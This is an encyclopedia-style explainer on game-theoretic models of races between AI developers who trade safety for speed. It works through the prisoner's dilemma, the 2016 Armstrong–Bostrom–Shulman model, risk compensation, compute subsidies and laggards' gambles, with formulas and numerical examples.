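# Game-theoretic models of AI races that trade safety for speed

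## What a game-theoretic model of an AI race contains

An AI race is a competition in which several developers of advanced artificial intelligence each want to finish first and can each gain speed by taking fewer precautions. The competitors may be firms, laboratories or states, and much of the literature calls them all teams. A game-theoretic model of an AI race is a mathematical description of who competes, what each team can choose, and what each could win or lose. Researchers use it to derive how much precaution the teams will take, and therefore how likely a disaster is. This line of work began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that became a journal article in 2016.

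These models show what outcome follows if teams have certain goals, information and choices. The mathematics cannot establish whether real laboratories meet those conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* treats the solutions of economic models as tools for analysis, much like equilibria in classical mechanics, and warns against taking them as predictions of what anyone will observe. The same caution applies to numbers. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) has three racing laboratories facing a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, but assumes that figure as a scenario rather than deriving it from the model. The model can show how much the figure changes when one assumption changes and the others stay fixed.

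### Two developers, two choices

In game theory, a game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers that show how each player ranks the possible outcomes. In the example below, two developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast without seeing the other's choice. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
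| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The numbers come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which uses them to illustrate the case for racing and then disputes that case. A developer does best when it rushes and its rival is careful (4), because it wins the race. The next best outcome is that both are careful (3), followed by both rushing (2), and the worst is being careful while the rival rushes (0). Only the order of the numbers matters, so replacing 4 with 400 would not change the argument.

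If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 2 by being fast. A does better by being fast whatever B does, so being fast strictly dominates being careful. B faces the same payoffs, so both go fast and get 2 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had been careful.

The outcome "both fast" is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone, whether or not the players like the result. If both are fast, whichever player slows down drops from 2 to 0, so neither has a reason to switch. The other three cells are not equilibria. From "both careful", A gains by switching to fast (3 becomes 4). From "A fast, B careful", B gains by speeding up (0 becomes 2), and in the mirror-image cell A gains in the same way.

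A game with this order of payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines it by the ordering T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation payoff for defecting alone, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, and S is the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating alone. The encyclopedia traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation. Albert Tucker later added the story about two prisoners to explain the idea to psychologists. In the first experiment, in 1950, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row. The colleagues did not settle into constant defection, the equilibrium of the hundred-round game.

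A promise between A and B changes the outcome only if something attached to it changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for breaking it. Without that, even if A believes B's promise to be careful, A does best by going fast, and B can see that too. Letting one of them move first doesn't help either. If A publicly commits to care, B gets 3 by being careful and 4 by going fast, so B goes fast. A foresees this and never makes the commitment.

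The bad outcome arises from what economists call an externality, an effect of someone's decision on people who have no part in it. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) describes the problem as prices that do not fully capture costs. When A switches from careful to fast while B stays careful, A moves from its second-best outcome to its best, without taking into account that B falls from its second-best to its worst.

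Suppose three laboratories have equal stakes, and a catastrophe would wipe out all of them. If one laboratory takes a shortcut that adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, it loses one percent of its own stake in expectation, and the three together lose three times as much. The laboratory therefore weighs only a third of the expected harm against its entire gain in speed. Gan calls the harm to the other two, which the laboratory ignores, the hazard externality.

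### The same table with other numbers

The prisoner's dilemma is one of several games that can model a race, though it is so famous that it can be mistaken for the definition of one. Small changes to the payoff table produce the others.

If the danger of rushing cuts the lone fast developer's payoff from 4 to 2.5, the best reply to a careful rival becomes care (3 against 2.5), while the best reply to a fast rival is still speed. The game then has two equilibria, "both careful" and "both fast", and the developers need confidence in each other to reach the first. This is the stag hunt, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains with two hunters who can catch a deer only together, while either can catch a hare alone. If instead the payoffs in the first table stay the same except that "both fast" is a calamity worth −1 to each developer, the best reply to a fast rival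 is to give way, and in each equilibrium one developer rushes while the other yields. This is the game of chicken. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, assigns capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, and brinkmanship to chicken. These labels depend on judgments about the payoffs, which can be disputed.

Changing the payoffs alone can remove the dilemma within a round. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses these payoffs for a single round: 2.4 for being unsafe against a safe rival, 2 each if both are unsafe, 1 each if both are safe, and 0.6 for being safe against an unsafe rival. Unsafe play still dominates, but two unsafe players do better than two safe ones, so the round contains no dilemma. Game theorists call such a game Deadlock.

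The whole race is another matter, because unsafe players build up a private risk of losing what they have earned. Leaving that risk out, two safe players expect 59 points over the race and two unsafe players 68. A probability $p$ of losing everything reduces the 68 to $68(1-p)$, which falls below 59 once

$$p > 1 - \frac{59}{68} \approx 0.13.$$

Above that level of risk, both players would be better off if both played safe, but unsafe play is still tempting in every round. A reader looking only at the one-round table would conclude that racing is good for both players.

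### What the modeller has to specify

The payoffs above came from nowhere in particular. A proper race model derives them, and to do so it has to fix six things.

A model of an AI race specifies the gap between the payoffs for winning and losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries that may race or join a moratorium, gives a payoff of 1 to a country that wins safely and $1-W$ to one that loses safely, where $W$ runs from 0 to 1. At $W=0$ a country does as well by losing safely as by winning safely, so it has no reason to hurry. The reward for cutting corners grows with $W$. Other models have no single finish line. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two teams divide a fixed market benefit every round in proportion to their speed, so a team moving twice as fast as its rival takes two thirds.

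Next comes the rule that turns speed into victory. The simplest rule hands the prize to whoever is ahead, by however little. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* softens this with a logistic curve: a country whose capability lead is $\Delta$ wins, if neither country races, with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures technological uncertainty. If $\sigma$ is very large the contest is close to a coin toss, and if it is tiny the leader almost always wins. Gan applies the same kind of curve to arrival dates. In that calibration a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5, which gives a laboratory one year ahead of two level rivals a 55 percent chance of the prize, against one third if all three are level. How surely a small lead wins is the decisiveness of the contest, and more of it makes for a faster and more dangerous race. Halving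 it in Gan's scenario lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent, and doubling it raises the chance to 81.

Another component is how much safety precautions slow development. In *To regulate or not* (2019), which models populations of developers, safe development costs money and is also slower by a fixed factor. The more a shortcut speeds up development, the stronger the reason to take it. Some recent models drop the separate choice of precautions and treat speed itself as the source of danger. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at its own steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the more capable firm is above the threshold. The firms choose between racing at full speed and pacing, which means holding capability back so that safety can keep up.

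Models of AI races differ in who bears the harm from a disaster. In *To regulate or not*, the risk falls only on the unsafe developer, so self-interest partly substitutes for regulation. In Fudenberg and Koh, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, so a careful firm can lose everything through a rival's haste. This is the hazard externality. Even the models with a shared disaster count only developers' losses. Fudenberg and Koh's firms care only about lost profits, and Gan leaves out losses beyond the laboratories' own stakes. Cooperation in these models therefore means cooperation among developers, and the pace they settle on may still be too fast for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they felt some of society's losses.

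The modeller must also decide what the teams know. They may know nobody's capability (no information), only their own (private information), or everyone's (public information), and this assumption can reverse a result. More knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams choose once. But temporarily hiding new capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms observe and respond to each other.

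Finally, the teams move either once or repeatedly. The game is static if they make a single simultaneous choice and dynamic if they can respond to what they have seen. Repetition matters because a team can punish a rival for what it did in an earlier round. In an example that takes the numbers in the first table at face value, another round follows each one with probability $q$, and each developer stays careful until the other goes fast once, then goes fast forever. Staying careful is worth $3/(1-q)$ in total. Going fast brings 4 now and 2 in every later round, which is worth $4 + 2q/(1-q)$. Staying careful is worth more whenever $q$ is above one half. If both developers know which round is the last, though, they go fast in it because nobody can punish them afterward. They then have no reason to be careful in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

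### From patent races to AI races

Most of these modeling tools predate the worry about AI. Around 1980, economists began to model patent races, in which firms spend money on research to reach an invention before their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh trace this work from Loury (1979), Lee and Wilde (1980) and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), who had each firm make one investment decision and studied how market structure affects the speed of research. Reinganum (1982) let firms commit to spending plans that vary over time. Fudenberg and co-authors in 1983, and Harris and Vickers in 1985 and 1987, let firms watch each other's progress, so firms could leapfrog their rivals or fall behind and give up. These models all have a contest for a prize, but they lack a disaster that harms everyone. A firm that ran too fast in a patent race wasted money, and its rivals lost a patent, but its research could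 not destroy the whole industry. Adding that possibility gives the losers a stake in how carefully the winner worked and gives every team a reason to slow down that was absent from patent races.

Armstrong and colleagues studied how the chance of disaster depends on four factors. The importance of capability, written $µ$, is the width of the range from which the teams' abilities are drawn, and it determines how much a team gains by skimping on safety. When $µ$ is large, the gain is small. Enmity, written $e$, is how much a team loses when a rival succeeds safely, from 0 for indifference to 1 for a loss as bad as a disaster. The other two factors are the number of competing teams and the information they have about capabilities.

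## The 2016 model and its simplest equilibrium

Armstrong and colleagues published their model in October 2013 as an eight-page technical report. Carl Shulman, one of the three, worked on it while a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The journal *AI & Society* printed a six-page version in 2016. Later modellers generally cite that version, so the model is usually dated 2016.

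In the report, Armstrong and colleagues list refinements that their model leaves out, such as fuzzy information about capability, different levels of enmity between different pairs of teams, and a race that unfolds over time. They think the simple version is enough to yield useful insights, and that it fits any technology race in which arriving first brings a large advantage. In the journal version, they add a sentence to the end of the abstract, writing that if the results persist in more realistic models, they point to ways of making AI development safer.

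### How the race works

In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first AI. Each team's capability $c$ is drawn independently and uniformly from the range 0 to $\mu$. Each team also chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is $c - s$, so taking more precautions lowers its score. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.

The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. With the remaining probability, $1 - s$, the AI causes a disaster that harms every team. Each team then receives

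$$u = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if its own AI succeeds} \\ 1 - e & \text{if a rival's AI succeeds} \\ 0 & \text{if there is a disaster.} \end{cases}$$

The enmity $e$ is the same between all teams. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain the model's terms in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, which extends the model to study a pledge by firms to give away part of any enormous profits. An enmity of 0.4 means that a team regards a rival's victory as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. A firm that bears its rivals no ill will still has high enmity if losing the race means losing the market. Bova and colleagues also point out that the payoffs require only that a disaster hit all firms equally and leave them with nothing, so it could be human extinction or an accident that led to a complete ban on the technology.

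Capability and safety are measured in the same unit, so we can use $\mu$ to compare them. Going from no precautions to full precautions sets a team back by the entire capability gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams when $\mu = 1$, and by a tenth of that gap when $\mu = 10$.

Suppose that three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and choose safety levels of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. Their scores are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, so the middle team wins, and its AI has a 30 percent chance of success. With $e = 0.5$, the winner's expected payoff is 0.3 and each loser's is 0.15. The strongest team could have won by cutting its safety level from 0.8 to 0.55, which would have raised its expected payoff from 0.15 to 0.55. The cut would also have lowered the chance of disaster from 70 to 45 percent, because the strongest team's safety level would still have been higher than the middle team's.

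Precautions slow a team down, but they also raise the value of winning. A team that wins with $s = 0$ is certain to cause a disaster and gets nothing from winning, so the teams in the model do not drop all precautions, however fierce the competition.

### The equilibrium when no team knows any capability

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model under three assumptions about what teams know. The easiest case to solve is the one with no information, in which a team does not know even its own capability. They concede that this may seem unusual, but argue that it was close to the real state of AI research when they wrote. Organisations knew what money and talent they had, but not how hard AI was or which route led to it, so they could not tell how capable they were of building it. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) generalise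 the model to two states racing for a dangerous military technology. They treat the no-information case as a lower bound on knowledge, and expect real states to have at least some idea of how to build the technology.

Teams that know nothing about capabilities all face the same problem, so we can look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same safety level $s$. The most capable team then wins, and each team has a $1/n$ chance of being the most capable. We can find the equilibrium value of $s$ by comparing what one team gains and loses if it cuts its safety level by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ while the others stay at $s$.

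The cut changes the winner only if the team would otherwise have lost by less than $\varepsilon$. Take the capability of its best rival as fixed. The team's own capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and $\mu$, so the chance that it lies in the strip of width $\varepsilon$ just below the rival's is $\varepsilon/\mu$. (The strip is cut short if the best rival is itself almost at the bottom of the range, but for small $\varepsilon$ this correction is negligible.)

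In those close races the team now wins where a rival would have won. Its own victory is worth $s$, the chance of success times a payoff of 1. A rival's victory would have been worth $s(1-e)$. The difference is $se$, so the expected gain from the cut is

$$\varepsilon \cdot \frac{se}{\mu}.$$

The loss comes from races the team would have won anyway, which happen with probability $1/n$. In those races, the chance of disaster is now higher by $\varepsilon$, and a disaster reduces the winner's payoff from 1 to 0. The expected loss is therefore $\varepsilon/n$.

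In equilibrium the gain and the loss must balance, since otherwise the team would want to change its safety level. Setting them equal and cancelling $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

A safety level cannot exceed 1, so if $\mu$ is at least as large as $en$, all teams take full precautions. Since every team has the same safety level, the chance of disaster is $1 - s$ whoever wins:

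$$\text{risk} = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{\mu}{en} & \text{if } \mu < en \\ 0 & \text{if } \mu \ge en. \end{cases}$$

In this version of the model, adding teams reduces each team's expected loss from cutting safety but doesn't change its gain. The gain stays the same because more rivals push the best one toward the top of the range, but the strip just below that rival stays equally wide. The loss falls because each team wins less often and so suffers less often from its own carelessness.

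The equilibrium is also self-correcting. If all teams were more careful than $\mu/(en)$, the winner's AI would be more likely to succeed, so winning would be worth more and each team would gain by cutting corners. If they were all less careful, winning would be worth so little that each team would do better to add precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might arrive at the equilibrium gradually, each trimming its precautions a little in response to the others. For example, if two teams with $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$ both take full precautions, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. But if B stays at full safety, A does best by lowering its safety to about 0.82, which raises its expected payoff to 0.54. B's best response to 0.82 is about 0.70, A's best response to that is about 0.62, and the steps get smaller as both safety levels approach 0.5.

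The teams stop cutting safety at a level of 0.5, where each has an expected payoff of 0.25. If A cuts further, to 0.4, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 59.5 percent, but its expected payoff falls to 0.238 because its AI is more likely to fail. If A goes back up to 0.6, its expected payoff falls to 0.243 because it wins less often. Both teams have given up half their safety, but each still wins half the time, as it did when both were careful. This is another prisoner's dilemma, except that each team chooses from a range of safety levels instead of between two options.

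### Some numbers

With $\mu = 1$, the formula gives the following results. The last two columns compare each team's expected payoff in equilibrium with what it would get if all teams took full precautions.

| Teams ($n$) | Enmity ($e$) | Safety level | Risk of disaster | Payoff in equilibrium | Payoff under full safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
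| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.625 |

Two rivals who mind losing as much as they mind a disaster (an enmity of 1) run a 50 percent risk of disaster, and five such rivals run an 80 percent risk. If two rivals mind losing only half as much as a disaster (an enmity of 0.5), the risk is zero. That is the highest enmity at which two rivals run no risk, and at 0.6 the risk is 17 percent.

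Two teams with an enmity of 1 and four teams with an enmity of 0.5 face the same risk, because $e$ and $n$ appear in the formula only as the product $en$. Halving enmity therefore has the same effect on safety as halving the number of teams. This equivalence holds only in the case without information, because $e$ and $n$ enter the formulas separately once teams know their own capabilities or everyone's.

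Because all the teams cut safety by the same amount, racing doesn't change any team's chance of winning, but it reduces each team's expected payoff by a share equal to the risk of disaster. For the five bitter rivals, that share is 80 percent.

All these percentages depend on $\mu = 1$, a convenient value not based on any measurement. With $\mu = 2$, the two bitter rivals would take full precautions.

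### The assumptions behind the result

The most questionable assumption may be that only the winner's precautions matter. Armstrong and colleagues argue in a footnote that a team that skimps on safety and so produces a disastrous AI before the others has won the race. This is reasonable if the first AI decides the outcome, but less reasonable if several teams have dangerous systems running at about the same time. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the assumption by letting the loser's safety level matter too.

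The derivation above shows why risk rises when the loser's safety level also counts. If overall safety is the average of the two bitter rivals' levels, a team that cuts its own level by $\varepsilon$ lowers overall safety by only $\varepsilon/2$. With $e = 1$, a rival's success is worth no more to the team than a disaster, so it bears this loss only if it wins. That happens half the time, so the expected loss is $\varepsilon/4$ instead of $\varepsilon/2$. The gain from the cut is unchanged, so the equilibrium safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the risk rises from 50 to 75 percent. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, in all three states of knowledge, risk grows with the loser's influence on safety.

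In the 2016 model the best score also wins for certain, even if the lead is minute. Here too Emery-Xu and colleagues relax the assumption. They apply the logistic curve described earlier to the gap between the two states' scores, with the decisiveness $m$ in place of $1/\sigma$. Without information, their equilibrium safety level for two states is

$$s = \min\left\{1, \; \frac{\mu}{2e\,[F(\mu) - F(0)]}\right\},$$

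where the bracket is the probability that a state's capability still lies between 0 and $\mu$ after the luck of the race has shifted it up or down. If luck plays no part, the bracket equals 1 and the formula is the original one for two teams. The more luck there is, the smaller the bracket and the higher the safety level, since a shortcut is worth less when chance may undo it. With $m = 5$, a lead of 0.2 wins about 73 percent of the time, and the two bitter rivals at $\mu = 1$ choose a safety level of 0.69. Their risk is then 31 percent instead of 50. Certain victory for the leader is thus an assumption that makes the race look more dangerous, while ignoring the losers' precautions makes it look safer.

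The one-for-one tradeoff between safety and speed is mostly a choice of units. If full precautions slowed a team half as much, the equilibrium safety level would double (up to the limit of 1), exactly as it would if $\mu$ doubled. The more important assumption is that speed falls linearly as safety rises. Moving from 0.1 to 0.2 slows a team by the same amount and prevents the same amount of risk as moving from 0.9 to 1, and a team that takes full precautions can rule out disaster altogether. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep this linear tradeoff.

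In Gan's model, laboratories choose how much of their computing power to spend on research. Halving this share from 50 to 25 percent delays the end of the race by a much smaller proportion. The period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field grows from 18 months to 22.1. The delay is short because the laboratory's stock of computing power keeps growing, so it reaches each later stage with more hardware. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no trade-off between speed and safety work, because safety advances at its own rate whatever the firms do.

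Teams in the 2016 model choose a safety level once and keep it. They cannot become more careful when a rival does, or as the danger gets closer, which a laboratory might well do if its leaders came to believe that their next system could be catastrophic. They also cannot stop, so some team always builds the AI. The race in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* instead runs over many rounds, and Fudenberg and Koh let firms change their speed at any moment or pause completely.

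The last restriction caps enmity at 1. Teams with a higher value would prefer a disaster to a rival's triumph, and Armstrong and colleagues put such teams outside the scope of their paper. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the cap. The no-information case can be solved without it. For example, two teams with $\mu = 1$ and $e = 2$ would choose a safety level of 0.25 and face a 75 percent risk. But a team that hated its rival that much would want to cause a disaster once it saw that it was losing, and it could not, because in the model only the winner's AI can do harm.

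## The cost of safety and the enmity between rivals

In the 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, which has four factors, the chance of disaster falls when the importance of capability (µ) rises and when enmity (e) falls. Both results hold whether the teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

Both effects come from races close enough for a cut in safety to change the winner. A larger µ makes such races rarer, and a lower e makes winning them worth less. If µ is close to zero, a team can overtake almost any rival with a slight cut in safety, and the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

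The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two teams.

| µ | e | Risk with no information | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

With no information or with public information, halving enmity lowers the risk as much as doubling µ, because the formulas depend only on the ratio of the two. Enmity matters less when information is private. Starting from µ = 1 and e = 1, doubling µ cuts the risk from 67 to 33 percent, but halving e cuts it only to 56 percent. Even with enmity close to zero, the risk is still 33 percent. A team that knows it is weak expects to win so rarely that its own carelessness does it little expected harm, so even slight enmity is enough to make it skimp on safety. A stronger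 team then can't add many precautions without losing to a weaker team that has taken fewer.

Armstrong and colleagues think µ depends largely on the technology, so people can do little about it beyond steering research toward approaches in which taking risks adds little speed. (The counterpart to µ in evolutionary models of AI races is the speed gain k, which is how many times faster an unsafe developer moves than a safe one.) They see more room to reduce enmity, by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging rival projects. Rivals could also agree in advance to share the prize.

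The relevant enmity is that of the people running the race, which may be much higher than everyone else's. According to an essay in TIME, most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune may care a great deal.

### When developers spend safety on speed

In the 2016 model, reducing how much precautions slow teams down lowers risk if a larger µ always does, because halving the speed lost for a given level of safety has the same effect as doubling µ. Without information, and short of full precautions, each team then doubles its safety level and gives up the same total speed as before.

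This result depends on how the 2016 model describes the tradeoff. Developers with better safety techniques may build more dangerous systems, just as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. Economists call this risk compensation. Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe made it central to their safety-performance tradeoff model, presented in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the model and presents an interactive version. The model starts from a curve that gives the best performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough moves the curve, so a system with the same performance is less likely to cause a disaster. The developer can keep performance the same and accept the lower risk, or increase performance until some or all of the old risk returns. A developer with rivals has a strong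 reason to increase performance.

Whether a safety breakthrough lowers risk depends on how much performance developers can still gain. Developers who have been holding performance back out of caution can raise it, and in the model their competition can cancel the whole benefit of the breakthrough. Developers who care little about safety may already be at what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where further performance is prohibitively expensive. They can't use the breakthrough to raise performance, so it lowers the risk. A series of small improvements may therefore start to reduce risk only once developers reach the boundary.

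Safety research does the most good among careless developers, a surprising result that follows directly from the assumption that they have already gained all the speed they can by neglecting safety. The boundary itself may shift, and Modeling Cooperation concedes that the model ignores safety research that also helps developers build more capable systems. In the model, a safety breakthrough can even raise the total risk, but only if it helps at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

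Competition makes risk compensation worse but isn't necessary for it. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a single laboratory that chooses how capable an AI to deploy, $C$, after other people have done an amount $S$ of safety work. The chance of surviving the deployment is $e^{-C/S}$, where $e$ is the mathematical constant and not enmity. A more capable system is more dangerous, and safety work offsets the danger. If everyone survives, the laboratory's payoff is $C + v$, where $v$ is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. The laboratory maximizes

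$$(C+v)\,e^{-C/S},$$

which it does by setting $C = S - v$, or by deploying nothing if $S$ is smaller than $v$.

With $v = 1$ and $S = 1$, the laboratory deploys nothing and survival is certain. If safety researchers double their work to $S = 2$, the laboratory deploys a system with $C = 1$ and the chance of survival drops to 61 percent. At $S = 4$ it is 47 percent, and it approaches 37 percent as safety work increases further. The laboratory's expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.21 and then to 1.89, while people who would suffer in a catastrophe but don't share the gains are worse off.

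The direction of the effect depends on $v$. Safety work raises the chance of survival only if the laboratory thinks life without AI is worse than a catastrophe. If it thinks the two are equally bad ($v = 0$), the chance stays at 37 percent whatever the safety researchers do. A laboratory that overestimates how much safety work has been done raises the risk, but the direction of the effect for each $v$ stays the same. If it believes the researchers have done twice as much as they have, the chance of survival at $v = 1$ and $S = 2$ falls from 61 to 22 percent.

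The essay's strongest assumption is that more capability always brings proportionally more benefit. *Notes on risk compensation* contrasts stock-car racing, where driving a little faster can win the race, with commercial aviation, where flying recklessly would save passengers only a few minutes. Safer aircraft at first led to more crashes, because hardly anyone would have flown in a plane as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes. Once people flew routinely, further improvements made each flight much safer, since pilots had little to gain from trading the added safety for speed. A race to build AI looks more like stock-car racing as long as a small lead in capability is worth a great deal. The essay gives training with human feedback as a possible example, since it makes language models more reliable and may have made laboratories comfortable releasing more capable ones. The size of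 this effect is left open.

### The price of computing power

A government or a chip supplier that cannot dictate safety levels may still influence what developers pay for computing power, usually called compute. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what that does to risk. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. An amount $X_p$ spent on performance and an amount $X_s$ spent on safety produce

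$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}.$$

The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how fast safety and performance grow with compute, and $A$ and $B$ are the developer's productivity at each. The exponent $\theta$ determines how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. It is large where performance and safety conflict, and small or negative where only safe products perform well. Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example of the second case, since few people will buy an unsafe one.

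In this model $s$ is the odds that the developer causes no disaster, so $s = 4$ means an 80 percent chance of safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. The winner gets 1 if there is no disaster. A disaster wipes out the prize and also lowers every developer's payoff by $d$. Unlike in the 2016 model, even a developer that loses can cause a disaster, although Jensen and colleagues also examine a version in which only the winner can.

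Substituting the first production function into the second gives

$$s = \frac{A}{B^{\theta}}\, X_s^{\alpha}\, X_p^{-\theta\beta}.$$

If a developer doubles its compute for both purposes, its odds of safety change by a factor of $2^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$. The odds rise if $\theta$ is below $\alpha/\beta$ and fall if $\theta$ is above it. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, an initial 80 percent chance of safety rises to 83 percent if $\theta = 0.5$ and drops to 77 percent if $\theta = 1.5$.

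Cheaper compute makes developers buy more of it for both safety and performance. This explains why Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price of compute makes two identical developers safer if and only if $\theta > \alpha/\beta$. If performance makes safety much harder to achieve, expensive compute reduces the danger. Otherwise, it reduces safety work more than it slows the race. Jensen and colleagues do not measure $\theta$. As a hint that cheaper compute could promote safety, they cite 2022 work by Bai and colleagues in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates with size. This is weak evidence, because models in 2022 were far less capable than the ones that worry people who write about AI races.

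Charging developers different prices has less predictable effects. A large enough discount for one developer can make the risk of disaster arbitrarily small, because its rival can no longer compete and the favoured developer can use its cheap compute for safety. This result assumes that the prize has a fixed size, since a developer that valued performance for its own sake would keep spending on it even without a rival. Smaller discounts can increase the risk because they intensify the race without ending it. When $\theta$ is high, the risk rises before it falls as the discount grows.

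The effect of a discount also depends on who gets it. If one developer is more productive at performance and $\theta$ is high, giving the discount to that developer does less damage than giving it to the other, because a wider gap reduces the pressure on the leader. Offering no discount is better still. If $\theta$ is low and both developers can cause a disaster, helping the leader is the worse choice, because it pushes the weaker developer to cut back on safety.

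Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing the developer most worried about safety works reliably only under narrow conditions. It is the better choice if only the winner can cause a disaster and the other developer believes that safety is trivially easy to achieve. When their beliefs differ less, subsidizing the less worried developer can be better. If the developers differ instead in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidize the less worried one. A discount for the cautious developer makes the reckless one cut corners to keep up, and the cautious developer's extra safety may not make up for that. If the reckless developer gets the discount, it can afford to be safer, and its cautious rival won't sacrifice much safety to catch it.

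All of these are discounts on compute that a developer may use as it likes. A subsidy for safety work alone would act like an increase in $A$, because each dollar spent on safety would buy more of it while performance cost as much as before. Risk compensation would remain a problem, since developers might still spend more on performance. Jensen and colleagues suggest future work on contracts that give a developer cheap compute in return for committing to a certain level of safety. They solve the model numerically at many combinations of parameters, and they describe their results as robust observations about the model, not proofs.

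### Laggards who gamble

In Jensen and colleagues' model, the gap between the developers affects risk, but no developer can wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, models two states that decide when to deploy a risky technology that would give the winner a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in every period. It can wait or deploy a version of the technology at any level up to its own.

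A state that deploys the most powerful version it knows how to build causes a disaster with probability $\delta_0$. If it deploys a version one level below its knowledge, which it understands better, the probability is only $\delta_1$. An attempt can also fail harmlessly, and the race then continues. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and wins without risk, unless its rival has also reached level 3, in which case each has an even chance of winning. The winner gets 0, the loser gets $-e$, and both states get $-1$ if there is a disaster, so enmity means the same as in the 2016 model.

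Consider a race in which the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt with the level 1 version settles the race, whether by a win or by a disaster. The laggard has no older version to fall back on, so it faces the higher risk $\delta_0$. If it expects to lose otherwise, a win saves it $e$ and a disaster costs it a further $1-e$. It therefore gambles, roughly, if

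$$e(p-\delta_0) > \delta_0(1-e), \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad ep > \delta_0.$$

If the laggard catches up, it can deploy a version of the same strength at the lower risk $\delta_1$. It has an even chance of winning if it waits, so its expected loss from waiting is $e/2$. An attempt is worthwhile if $ep/2 > \delta_1$, that is, if $ep > 2\delta_1$.

Stafford and colleagues prove that this second threshold is exact when, among other conditions, $\delta_1$ is low, $\delta_0$ is intermediate and research is either slow or fast. They also prove that $ep$ has a higher threshold, which the rough calculation approximates. When $ep$ is below both thresholds, the states wait until one has mastered the technology, and there is no risk. When $ep$ is between them, a laggard holds back unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. When $ep$ is above both,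 the laggard gambles while it is behind, and the danger falls if it draws level.

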